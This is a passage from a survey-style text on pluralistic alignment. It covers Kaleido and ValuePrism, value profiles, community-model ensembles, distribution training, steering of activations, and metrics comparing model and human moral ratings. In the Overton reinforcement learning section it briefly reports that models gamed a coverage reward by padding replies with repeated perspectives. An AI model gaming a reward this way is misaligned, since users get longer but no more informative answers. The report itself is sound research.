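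Gölz and colleagues also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the *β*/2 limit. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other reply beats more than half the time. A method with a better worst case doesn't always give a better result. If everyone in the example chose consistently, Nash learning would pick A, which beats both of the others but has the lowest mean. Researchers also dispute how badly RLHF does in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a reply to Gölz and colleagues subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

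### When to give no single verdict

A system can avoid some of these problems if it recognises contested cases and doesn't reduce people's judgements of them to one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which standard lay behind each choice. Differences between the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in the predicted scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the model had detected the different standards. A wide range of scores could also come from careless or wavering answers, so it is a reason to examine a case but doesn't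 prove moral disagreement.

The case for withholding a verdict is strongest when reasonable aggregation rules give different answers, as they do for A and B, because any verdict then partly reflects the developer's choice of rule. An even split among a few annotators is a weaker reason, since it can arise by chance. If 70% of a population holds a view, a random sample of ten people will lack a majority for it about 15% of the time.

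Sometimes people disagree because the question leaves something out. Several people interviewed about kidney patients said they needed more information before they could judge. In the memoir case, an assistant could ask the daughter about her father's plans before commenting on her lie. If he has no plans to publish, it could explain why most people would excuse the lie and why some still wouldn't.

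Withholding a verdict has drawbacks too. When nearly everyone agrees that an act is wrong, a balanced discussion of it would mislead the user about how contested it is. When a decision can't wait, such as who receives a single kidney, the developer can at least choose the aggregation rule openly and in advance, and keep the individual judgements so that others can check what the outcome would have been under a different rule.

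## Building a model that represents several values

Keeping people's judgements separate is useful only if a model can use the differences between them. Value Kaleidoscope, or Kaleido, is worth examining in full because it lists the considerations for and against an act and can combine them into a verdict. Other approaches describe individual people in words, combine several models, change a model's training, or steer a model towards chosen values as it generates text.

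### Kaleido's data

Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million situations visitors had typed into Delphi's public demonstration. They removed text that didn't describe an action or had nothing to do with morality, and limited toxic and sexual material, which left 31,000 situations. These reflect what people like to ask a moral chatbot. The largest cluster contains 732 situations about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Another 77 situations concern killing or saving mosquitoes, and 62 concern lying to friends to protect their feelings.

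The team then had GPT-4 list the values (goods or ideals that people pursue), rights (claims that people have against others) and duties that bear on each situation. GPT-4 also explained each entry in a sentence and labelled its valence, meaning whether it supports the act, opposes it, or could do either depending on context. The dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, or about seven per situation. GPT-4 did not have to choose from a fixed list, and the entries include 4,200 different values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties. The dataset cost $1,043.80 to generate, less than half a cent per entry.

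Kaleido, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters in its standard version, learned four tasks from this data: naming a consideration, judging its relevance, giving its valence and explaining it. To teach relevance, the researchers used GPT-4's entries for a situation as positive examples and entries from other situations as negative ones.

### One lie, step by step

Sorensen and colleagues illustrate the tasks with "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings". The system handles it in five steps.

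1. The model writes the 100 candidates it finds most probable, such as "honesty" and "friend's well-being".
2. It gives each candidate a relevance score between 0 and 1. The system sorts the candidates by score and drops those below a threshold, such as "economic well-being".
3. The system goes down the sorted list and drops any candidate whose wording or meaning is too close to one it has already kept. It compares values only with values, rights with rights and duties with duties.
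4. The model gives each remaining candidate a probability of supporting the lie, opposing it, or doing either. Honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.
5. The model writes a short explanation for each, for example that someone who values honesty may prefer the truth even if it hurts.

A finished list has about eight entries. The table shows how five candidates might fare. The scores and two of the candidates, "being honest" and "duty to be truthful", are invented.

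| Candidate | Relevance | Result | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value: honesty | 0.9 | Kept | 90% opposes, 10% either |
| Value: friend's well-being | 0.9 | Kept | 90% supports, 10% either |
| Duty: duty to be truthful | 0.8 | Kept | 90% opposes, 10% either |
| Value: being honest | 0.7 | Dropped, repeats honesty | – |
| Value: economic well-being | 0.1 | Dropped, not relevant | – |

To get a verdict on an act *a*, the system multiplies the valence *V* of each consideration *v* by its relevance *R* and adds up the results:

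*V*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *R*(*v* | *a*) × *V*(*v* | *a*).

With only the two values in the list, the totals, scaled to add up to 100%, are 45% for supporting the lie, 45% for opposing it and 10% for either. Adding the duty to be truthful changes them to 31%, 59% and 10%. The system now leans against the lie, although the duty adds little that honesty didn't already cover. Kaleido's real output has the same problem. For stealing candy from a baby, it lists respect for property as a value, as a right and as a duty, and the sum counts all three.

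The formula lets users see which considerations produced a verdict and give a weight of zero to any they reject. This transparency comes with lower accuracy. On the part of Delphi's data that came from ETHICS, Kaleido's verdicts were right 77.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for Delphi, which was trained directly on verdicts of this kind.

The totals can also indicate whether people are likely to disagree. Sorensen and colleagues measured how evenly the totals were spread using entropy, −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the share of each valence. A split of 45%, 45% and 10% has an entropy of 1.37 bits, while a list that is 90% opposed and 10% "either" has 0.47. In MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 moral scenarios, entropy tended to be higher for the ambiguous scenarios than for the clear-cut ones. It was also higher for social norms that crowdworkers thought fewer than half of people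 would accept than for norms they thought almost everyone would. Contrasting values therefore help identify contested cases. But the crowdworkers were guessing what other people think, and the MoralChoice labels don't record how people voted, so the test doesn't show that Kaleido can predict how a population divides.

### How far people approve of the lists

Three crowdworkers checked each of GPT-4's entries for a tenth of the situations. All three approved 91% of the entries and 87% of the valence labels. When asked for missing values, rights or duties, crowdworkers suggested one 0.35% of the time.

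The 91% is less informative than it looks. Individual crowdworkers approved 97% of entries, and if each had rejected 3% at random, all three would still have approved about 91% (0.97³). Their kappa was 0.04, barely above chance agreement. Sorensen and colleagues point out that kappa is often low when nearly all answers are the same, but here the crowdworkers did seldom reject the same entries. Most entries may well be good, but the rejections are little help in finding the bad ones.

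In a second study, 613 annotators from varied social groups in the United States said whether they agreed with each entry and whether their own perspective was missing. They agreed with 81% of the entries and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. The 30% probably overstates the gaps, because some annotators wrote only "Yes" without naming the perspective, and others gave verdicts instead of values. It is still far above the earlier figure of 0.35%, and the difference shows how much the reported rate depends on the question asked.

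The researchers ran 32 tests, covering characteristics such as race, religion and politics, and found no significant difference between groups in either answer after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, two results fell below the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce. But the tests compared average rates of agreement, so they could miss groups that agree equally often but with different things. For sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, 16 of 17 liberals but only 7 of 17 conservatives accepted a duty to protect life. For giving people things for free, 8 of 9 conservatives but only 4 of 16 liberals accepted an appeal to personal responsibility. Differences like these would largely cancel out in an average, though chance may explain part of the gaps because these examples are among the most extreme of 683 entries.

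All these figures measure approval, which is weaker evidence than having people produce the considerations themselves. Someone who sees "honesty" on a list about the daughter's lie will probably accept it, even if their own objection was that her father trusted her. Readers may also miss mistakes in a plausible list. For example, Kaleido marks a duty to follow traffic laws as opposing driving at the maximum speed of the road, although driving at the limit is legal. A harder test would have people write down their reasons before seeing any list, then count how many of those reasons Kaleido finds.

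Length also affects how people judge the lists. Crowdworkers compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations and preferred the standard version of Kaleido 55.5% of the time overall and 65.1% of the time for coverage. Its lists averaged 8.2 entries and GPT-4's averaged 7.0. When the researchers adjusted Kaleido to write about 11 entries, it won 86.1% of comparisons for coverage and 69.0% for accuracy. With five entries, it won only 27.4% for coverage and 32.4% for accuracy. Longer lists probably explain some of the standard version's success against GPT-4, but length isn't the only factor, since the smallest version of Kaleido averaged 8.5 entries and won only 32% of comparisons overall.

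### Values written by a model

GPT-4 was a sensible choice for writing a first draft of the dataset. Sorensen and colleagues thought their own lists were more accurate but that GPT-4's were often broader, and paying people to write the whole dataset would have cost far too much. Having people check a tenth of it cost $4,680, more than four times as much as generating all of it with GPT-4.

Because of this choice, however, Kaleido's relevance scores predict whether GPT-4 would have listed a consideration. The team asked 18 people whether each of 700 considerations was relevant. Kaleido's scores had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share who said yes, which accounts for less than 10% of the variation. The training data can also teach the model to ignore a relevant consideration. If GPT-4 left out trust when it listed considerations about a lie, trust could be taken from another situation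 and used as a negative example for that lie.

ValuePrism contains a match for 40 of the 41 rights that the researchers found in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This is some evidence of breadth, but it is less reassuring about local or unusual values than about well-known rights, which must have appeared many times in GPT-4's training data.

### Predicting one person's judgements

Kaleido can show that honesty and kindness conflict, but not which one a particular person will put first. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, also led by Taylor Sorensen, addresses this with a short description of each person's values. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a profile that might explain them, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". A second model reads the profile and predicts how the person will rate something new. The researchers trained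 only the second model, which helps keep the profiles in ordinary language rather than a code that only the two models can use.

They measured how much useful information a profile keeps by comparing prediction errors. Suppose the second model's average error is 1.00 when it knows nothing about the person, 0.80 when it sees their past ratings and 0.85 when it sees only the profile. The ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the useful information. The real figure was over 70% in all four of the larger datasets. Profiles also predicted ratings better than demographic details did, except in a US opinion survey where political affiliation was very informative.

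This matters for the problem of small groups because a developer can group people by profile instead of by age or religion. In DICES, the dataset of chatbot safety ratings, just two profile groups kept 60% of the useful information, one with a high tolerance for offensive language and the other more sensitive to harm. When the raters were divided into four groups, each group still had a similar mix of demographic backgrounds, so sorting them by age or ethnicity would have missed the most important difference between them.

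A profile is still a guess. Someone who accepts every white lie may care about kindness, dislike confrontation or think honesty is overrated, and these reasons would lead to different judgements in other cases. The researchers suggest letting people edit their own profiles, which would also reduce the privacy risk of inferring someone's values without asking. The profiles also did poorly at predicting which items people would agree about. They explained less than 20% of the variation, although the true level of agreement was itself uncertain because each item had only about five raters. The results for moral judgements need particular caution because they come from ValuePrism, where each "rater" is a value, right or duty generated by GPT-4 and not a person.

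### Modelling communities and populations

A developer without ratings from individuals can try to model whole communities. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) fine-tunes six small language models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each comments on the user's question, and a larger model then uses the comments in one of three ways. For Overton pluralism it summarises them all, and for steerable pluralism it picks the one that best fits the requested perspective. For distributional pluralism it answers the question once after reading each comment, and the system combines the results:

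*d* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*,

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distribution of answers given the comment from community *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that community's share of the population. If two communities of equal size accept the daughter's lie 70% and 40% of the time, the combined figure is 55%.

The method works with models that developers can reach only through an interface, though the distributional version needs the interface to report token probabilities. If a community is missing, a developer can add another small model without retraining the large one. In the original tests, the method increased the share of ValuePrism's values covered in answers by an average of 68.5%.

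Later tests were less favourable. On health questions, *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the community models lowered coverage for six of the seven main models tested. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) used the method to predict the most common survey answer in various American groups. Accuracy fell from 51–57% with a simple prompt to 39–48% with the community models. The choice of communities probably explains much of this, since six models of political media can add little to an answer about removing a tumour. A capable main model may also already contain more information about a group's opinions than the small community models do.

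The weighted sum also assumes that each community model answers as its community would. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, calls this a strong assumption that is difficult to test, and trains a single model directly on people's answers instead. Rather than one correct answer per question, Jo uses the full spread of answers and minimises the cross-entropy

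−Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*) log *Q*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of people who give answer *y* and *Q*(*y*) is the model's probability of giving it. For the memoir, *P* is 55% "acceptable", 30% "wrong" and 15% "it depends". With natural logarithms, a model that answers 90%, 5% and 5% has a loss of 1.41. The lowest possible loss is 0.97, which the model reaches only by matching the three shares exactly.

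Jo trained a small model, with 1 billion parameters, on questions from US opinion surveys. Jo compared the model's answers with people's using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move between answers, and how far along the scale, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. Training reduced the mean distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best single temperature for the original model reduced it only to 0.17, because temperature changes how concentrated the probability is but not which answer is most likely. Training on one subject usually improved predictions on others, and training on questions about politics especially helped to predict trust in institutions.

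The training also changed abilities unrelated to opinion surveys. The model's general knowledge got worse on a standard test, perhaps because learning to spread its answers over A, B, C and D made it less sure when only one was correct. A second model learned from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. Its general knowledge improved, but it lost much of its creative ability. It cut off about a third of its short stories and consistently stopped jokes before the punchline, probably because it had learned to give answers of a few words. Larger models may be less affected, but a developer who trains a model on survey answers should also test its other abilities.

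### Rewarding answers that cover several views

Matching proportions doesn't help a user who wants to hear all sides in a single reply. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models to write such replies by rewarding them for covering more views.

For each situation, the model writes several replies, each with a list of perspectives and a readable summary. A separate program compares the list with a set of reference views from ValuePrism. Each reply's reward consists of up to 1.5 points for covering the reference views, up to 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct and up to 0.2 for following the format. If there are five reference views of the daughter's lie, a reply that matches three of them has a coverage of 60%. If it lists four perspectives but two are paraphrases of each other, only 75% of its list counts as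 distinct. Training then makes replies more probable if their reward is above the average for their situation.

The matching has to be one-to-one, because otherwise several versions of "lying is dishonest" could all count as matches. When the researchers removed this rule, the average score on situations with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 39.4. (The score is the average probability, according to another language model, that the reply expresses a reference view.)

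Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 47.2 on situations with five or more reference views. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when told to give several perspectives, and Modular Pluralism also scored 39.2. But both the training and this test used ValuePrism, so part of the advantage may come from learning what GPT-4's lists usually contain. On a different benchmark of social and political questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the small model, 0.441 to 0.428. The training still helped there, since the same small model scored 0.337 when only told to give several perspectives.

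A model can also earn this kind of reward without becoming more informative. When Fu and colleagues removed the points for distinctness, replies kept getting longer during training and more of the perspectives were repetitions, while coverage hardly changed. The reward also gives a rare view the same credit as a common one.

### Steering towards chosen values

Retraining is slow, and a developer may want to change which values a model expresses from one question to the next. VISPA does this by changing a model's internal activations while it writes, as Yu and colleagues did with the moral foundations. Its pool of 31 values includes Schwartz's ten basic values, moral theories such as utilitarianism and Ubuntu, and ideas such as karma and honour that Western lists often leave out. For each question, a separate model picks the six most relevant values. The system then writes one comment for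 each, and a main model merges the comments or uses them individually, as in Modular Pluralism.

To express a value *V*, the system adds a vector to the activations:

*ĥ* = *h* + *λ<sub>V</sub>v<sub>V</sub>*.

Here *h* is the original activation, *v<sub>V</sub>* is a direction learned from pairs of texts that differ in their attitude to the value, and *λ<sub>V</sub>* sets the strength. Each comment uses only one value, because adding several directions at once makes the model unstable and weakens the effect of each.

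On health questions, VISPA covered more of the reference values than any rival system for five of the seven main models. For LLaMA2-7B, coverage rose from 20.8% to 35.9%. Choosing the right values seems to have contributed little to this increase, since six values picked at random still gave 34.0%. Zheng and colleagues tried random values on six models, and careful selection changed coverage by −0.3 to +4.9 percentage points compared with random values. Much of the gain apparently comes from writing several comments from different angles.

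The fixed pool can also miss values that matter in a case. One test case is about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The reference values are protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement, none of which clearly covers property or the environment.

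Kim and colleagues built ValueFlow, which also specifies how strongly a model should express each value, from −2 (strongly rejects) to +2 (strongly values). It does this mainly through instructions in the prompt. They also tried changing the model's activations but found that this gave limited control. This doesn't necessarily contradict VISPA's result, because writing a comment that mentions honesty is easier than expressing honesty at a chosen strength.

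Measuring that strength is difficult too. When language models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, in 48% of cases they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value. Kim and colleagues therefore have a model rank each reply among five reference texts whose strength they have already estimated. In their comparison, ranking texts instead of rating them reduced such disagreements to 29%. Each value has its own scale, so a score of 5 for honesty and 5 for kindness doesn't mean a reply expresses both equally. A developer can't simply add the two scores to decide whether to excuse the daughter.

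The team built value profiles for groups of Americans from 5% of the survey data and put them in the prompt. Compared with only naming the group, this raised three models' accuracy in predicting the group's most common answer by 2 to 5 percentage points on average. Some individual values were harder to control than others. The team could hardly shift the models on conformity in either direction, and could increase the models' hedonism but not reduce it much. When the team set five values to different strengths, the one at +2 dominated the reply, and values set below zero usually moved only towards neutral. A person who cares a great deal about kindness and dislikes blunt honesty might therefore get replies that are very kind but neutral on blunt honesty.

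### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Kind of pluralism | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | Overton; steerable by changing weights | Situations with lists of considerations | Plausible lists that omit or repeat considerations |
| Value profiles | Steerable, for individuals | Several ratings from each person | Wrong guesses about a person's reasons |
| Modular Pluralism | All three | Text from each community, and its share of the population | Communities that don't suit the question |
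| Training on distributions | Distributional | The spread of people's answers to many questions | Damage to unrelated abilities |
| Overton reinforcement learning | Overton | Reference views for each situation | Learning the reference list, or padding answers |
| VISPA | All three | Contrasting texts for each value, and access to a model's activations | A fixed pool that lacks the relevant value |
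| ValueFlow | Steerable, with chosen strengths | Texts ranked by how strongly they express a value | Uneven control, with one value dominating |

An assistant could combine some of these approaches, using Kaleido to find the considerations in a case and a user's own edited profile to decide which to discuss first. Training on distributions has the most direct evidence for estimating public opinion, because the model learns from real people's answers and Jo tests it on them too.

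All the other approaches in the table depend on ValuePrism to some extent. Kaleido and the Overton models learned from it, ValueFlow draws on it for rights and duties, and some of the tests of value profiles, Modular Pluralism and VISPA use it. Their successes are therefore not fully independent. If GPT-4 tended to leave out a kind of reason when it wrote the lists, a model could leave it out too and still score highly on any test that uses those lists as the reference.

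## Measuring how closely a model matches people

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the morality of 464 short scenarios and compared its ratings with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.95. A model can correlate highly with people while misjudging nearly every case, and even a model that predicts every average correctly may be wrong about how much people disagree. Some researchers nonetheless took results like this as a sign that language models could replace human participants in psychology studies.

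### Correlation and agreement

For human averages *x<sub>i</sub>* and model ratings *y<sub>i</sub>*, with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)² Σ(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ȳ*)²).

Subtracting the means and dividing by the spreads removes differences in overall level and strength. A model would still score 1 if it rated every scenario two points higher than people do, or if its ratings were all half as strong as theirs. The table gives an invented example with eight scenarios, rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

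| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | −3.6 | −3.1 | −2.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Model rating | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation is 0.98, although the model is off by nearly 0.9 points on average and gives eight distinct cases only three different scores. Even a model that answered −4 for the first four scenarios and 4 for the rest would have a correlation of 0.88. Most of the variation in the human averages is between clearly bad and clearly good acts, so a model can get a high correlation by telling these apart, even if it can't tell which of two wrongs is worse.

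Real models make similar errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a paper in *Scientific Reports* by Matthew Grizzard's team. The team compared ratings of 60 situations by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. One model used only nine different ratings and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values.

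Averaging partly explains the contrast between 9 and 57. Someone who answers in whole numbers from −4 to 4 can give only nine different ratings, but the average of 100 such answers can take 801 values. Because of chance, two situations that people regard as equally bad will also rarely get exactly the same average. A fairer comparison would round the human averages to the model's precision. In the example, rounding to whole numbers reduces the human averages from eight distinct values to six, so averaging explains that drop but not the further drop to the model's three. Rounding also can't explain a gap of more than half a point, so the gaps in 52 situations are better evidence against the models than the number of distinct ratings.

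Some of any gap between a model's ratings and people's average ratings comes from chance in the human sample. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 Americans. When the researchers randomly split the data in half, the averages from the two halves differed by 0.23 points. A model whose ratings matched the true population averages would differ from the full sample's averages by about half as much, or 0.12 points, because chance would affect only one side of the comparison and the full sample is twice the size of each half.

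The four models tested had correlations between 0.93 and 0.97 with people's averages. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but Qwen-3-32B had the smallest mean squared error, 0.57 compared with 1.00 for GPT-5 and 1.92 for GPT-3.5. The square roots of these errors range from about 0.8 to 1.4 points. Even allowing for the extra weight that squaring gives to large misses, the models were several times further from people than chance would explain.

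Dillion and colleagues also found that the three newer models rated scenarios neither too high nor too low overall, and suggest that this may be a sign of progress since the models Grizzard tested. But their test can't detect the pattern Grizzard found, because errors from rating bad acts too low and good acts too high cancel out. In the invented example, the model's average error is only 0.08 points if positive and negative errors offset each other. A developer should report the average size of the errors, regardless of direction, separately for bad, neutral and good acts.

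### Rewording the scenarios

The 2023 scenarios came from published studies, so models may have been trained on very similar sentences. Critics of the idea that models can simulate people reworded 30 of the scenarios, usually changing only a few words but greatly altering the meaning. A total of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions.

| Change to the scenario | Average human rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
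|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

The rewording moved human ratings by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Llama-3.1 70B's ratings moved by 1.18 points, and those of Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments, by 1.25. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but the correlations on the reworded ones ranged from 0.46 for GPT-3.5 to 0.64 for Llama.

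Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the new sentences make little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They tested 144 scenarios, including 72 rewritten to change who gets hurt or helped, how vulnerable that person is, or whether the act is intentional. The correlations for the rewritten scenarios were between 0.89 and 0.95, only slightly below the 0.97 to 0.98 for the originals. Two of the four models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were also in the critics' test, so confusing sentences probably account for much of the disagreement in that test. The average human ratings of the critics' reworded scenarios also cover a narrower range, from −1.87 to 3.01 instead of −3.49 to 3.40, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

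These replies don't explain every failure. The sentence about a campaign to release people who were rightly convicted is clear, yet GPT-4o-mini rated the campaign almost as highly as possible. The models in the critics' test are now old, but the method remains useful if the new sentences are clear. A developer can vary the morally relevant details, as Haas and colleagues recommend, and compare how much the model's ratings and people's ratings change. The developer also needs pairs of scenarios that differ only in wording, because models sometimes contradict themselves when someone paraphrases a question.

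### Comparing distributions

An average doesn't show how people divide. For that, a researcher compares the human distribution *P* with the model's distribution *Q*. The simplest measure is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ<sub>*y*</sub> |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*):

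JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*) log<sub>2</sub>(*P*(*y*)/*M*(*y*)) + ½ Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *Q*(*y*) log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*(*y*)/*M*(*y*)).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. Because it depends on ratios, it penalises a model more for missing a rare answer than for being slightly wrong about a common one. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, so Wu and Bodhwani advise stating which one a result uses.

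Neither measure takes the order of the answers into account. If everyone rates an act 5 out of 5, a model that always answers 4 and one that always answers 1 both have a total variation distance of 1. Wasserstein distance separates them. For answers one step apart, it adds up the differences between the cumulative shares *F*, meaning the share of answers at or below each point *k* on the scale:

W(*P*, *Q*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*F<sub>P</sub>*(*k*) − *F<sub>Q</sub>*(*k*)|.

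The first model's distance is 1 and the second's is 4. Jo used total variation instead for the *Family Feud* answers, which have no natural order.

Normalised entropy divides the entropy used in the tests of Kaleido by its highest possible value, which is log *n* for *n* possible answers:

*H* = −Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*) / log *n*.

Normalised entropy measures how evenly answers are spread, from 0 if everyone gives the same answer to 1 if all answers are equally common. Comparing a model's entropy with people's shows whether the model's answers are too uniform or too varied, but not whether the model favours the same answers as people.

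Suppose 70% of a group call an act fine, 20% call it borderline and 10% call it wrong. The table compares four possible predictions with these shares, which have an entropy of 0.73.

| Prediction (fine, borderline, wrong) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
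| 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.365 | 1.20 | 0.73 |

The first prediction is based on an example from Wu and Bodhwani. Its total variation distance is only 0.10, yet it gives no probability to an answer that one person in ten chose. The second has the same distance but gives some probability to all three answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost six times as large for the first, though 0.057 still looks small on a scale that goes up to 1. The cross-entropy that Jo minimised in training would be infinite for the first prediction because of the zero probability. The last prediction has exactly the right entropy even though it reverses the group's opinion. A researcher should therefore report a distance and list the answers that a noticeable share of people gave but the model almost never did.

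Wu and Bodhwani use the same distances to test whether steering a model works. They measure the model's distance from the target group with and without steering, and subtract the steered distance from the unsteered one. Suppose 20% of a religious group accept the daughter's lie about the memoir, and a model accepts it 55% of the time by default but 5% of the time when asked to answer as a member of the group. Steering has moved the model's answers by 50 percentage points, but has reduced its distance from the group only from 0.35 to 0.15, because the model now exaggerates the group's disapproval.

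### The noise floor

Two random samples from the same population rarely give identical results. Suppose a population divides evenly over the lie, and two researchers each ask 32 people. For a sample of 32, the share who accept it has a standard error of 0.088, as calculated earlier. The difference between the two shares has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.125. If this difference roughly follows a bell curve, its average size is √(2/π) times the standard deviation:

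0.798 × 0.125 ≈ 0.10.

The two samples therefore differ by about 10 percentage points on average, even though they come from the same population. With only two possible answers, this difference is also the total variation distance between them. A model whose distance from one sample is 0.10 is as close to it as another group of 32 people would be on average. Even a model that gave exactly 50% would be about 7 points from a sample of 32 on average.

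For any number of answers, with *n* people in each sample, the expected distance is approximately

Σ<sub>*y*</sub> √(*P*(*y*)(1 − *P*(*y*)) / (π*n*)).

This noise floor rises as the scale gets finer. With 32 people in each sample and all answers equally common, it is 0.10 for two possible answers, 0.20 for five and 0.28 for nine. Lowering it to 0.05 takes about 130 people per sample for two answers and about 1,000 for nine. A developer who replaces "acceptable" and "wrong" with a nine-point scale will therefore see larger distances even if the model is no worse.

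Asking more questions doesn't remove the problem. Distances are never negative, so they can't cancel out, and the average over 1,000 questions would still be about 0.10 with two possible answers and samples of 32. Researchers can estimate the floor for their own data by repeatedly splitting the human participants in half and measuring the distance between the halves, though each half is smaller than the full sample.

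Measuring a model from a small number of answers also adds noise. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, drew 30 answers from each human distribution in their benchmark and found that these samples differed from the full distributions by 0.115 on average. A model that matched the human distributions exactly would therefore get the same average score if it were measured from 30 answers.

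### Token probabilities, samples and self-reports

Researchers can obtain a model's distribution in at least three ways. They can read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens for each option, such as "A" and "B". They can collect many answers, either by sampling repeatedly or by asking for a sequence of answers in a single reply. They can also ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option.

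If the model answers immediately with a single token, repeated sampling at temperature 1 gives the same distribution as the token probabilities, apart from sampling error. The two methods can give different results if the model explains its reasoning first, refuses to answer or words its answer differently. Self-reported percentages are a different kind of output, because the model is asked about other people. A model may have learned from surveys and news reports that the public is divided over an issue, but still give one side's answer nearly every time because of its preference training.

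Meister and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on how it expresses a distribution. They told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to the tokens for heads and tails were badly wrong, even though the prompt gave the correct figure. The models did much better when they wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages. The team then asked models to match how particular groups answered questions about politics, culture and interest in books.

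| Method (mean total variation distance) | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Token probabilities after adjusting the temperature | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Self-reported percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |

Treating all options as equally likely would have scored 0.363, which is better than either model's unadjusted token probabilities. A study that used only those probabilities would conclude that GPT-4 had no information about these groups' opinions, but its stated percentages show that it had a good deal. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) relies on self-reported percentages for this reason.

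Later tests mostly agree, but the best method depends on the model. When Dillion and colleagues asked four models to rate each scenario 500 times, the spread of ratings was a poor guide to human disagreement. GPT-5 did much better when it estimated the share of people who would choose each rating. Qwen-3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and did better when it estimated an average and a standard deviation, which the researchers used to build a distribution. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark of behavioural science tasks, most general-purpose models were also more accurate when they described a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers. Models trained on human behaviour tended to be more accurate when sampled. The 70-billion-parameter version of Centaur, for example, ranked second when sampled and last when it had to describe a distribution.

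The right measurement depends on what a developer wants to claim. A developer who wants to estimate public opinion can use a model's self-reported percentages, after checking them against real surveys. But distributional pluralism is an aim for a model's answers, and most users ask for advice, not percentages. If a model reports that 45% of people wouldn't accept the daughter's lie, but its advice to every user is that the lie is fine, its answers don't represent that disagreement.

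### Testing coverage with OvertonBench

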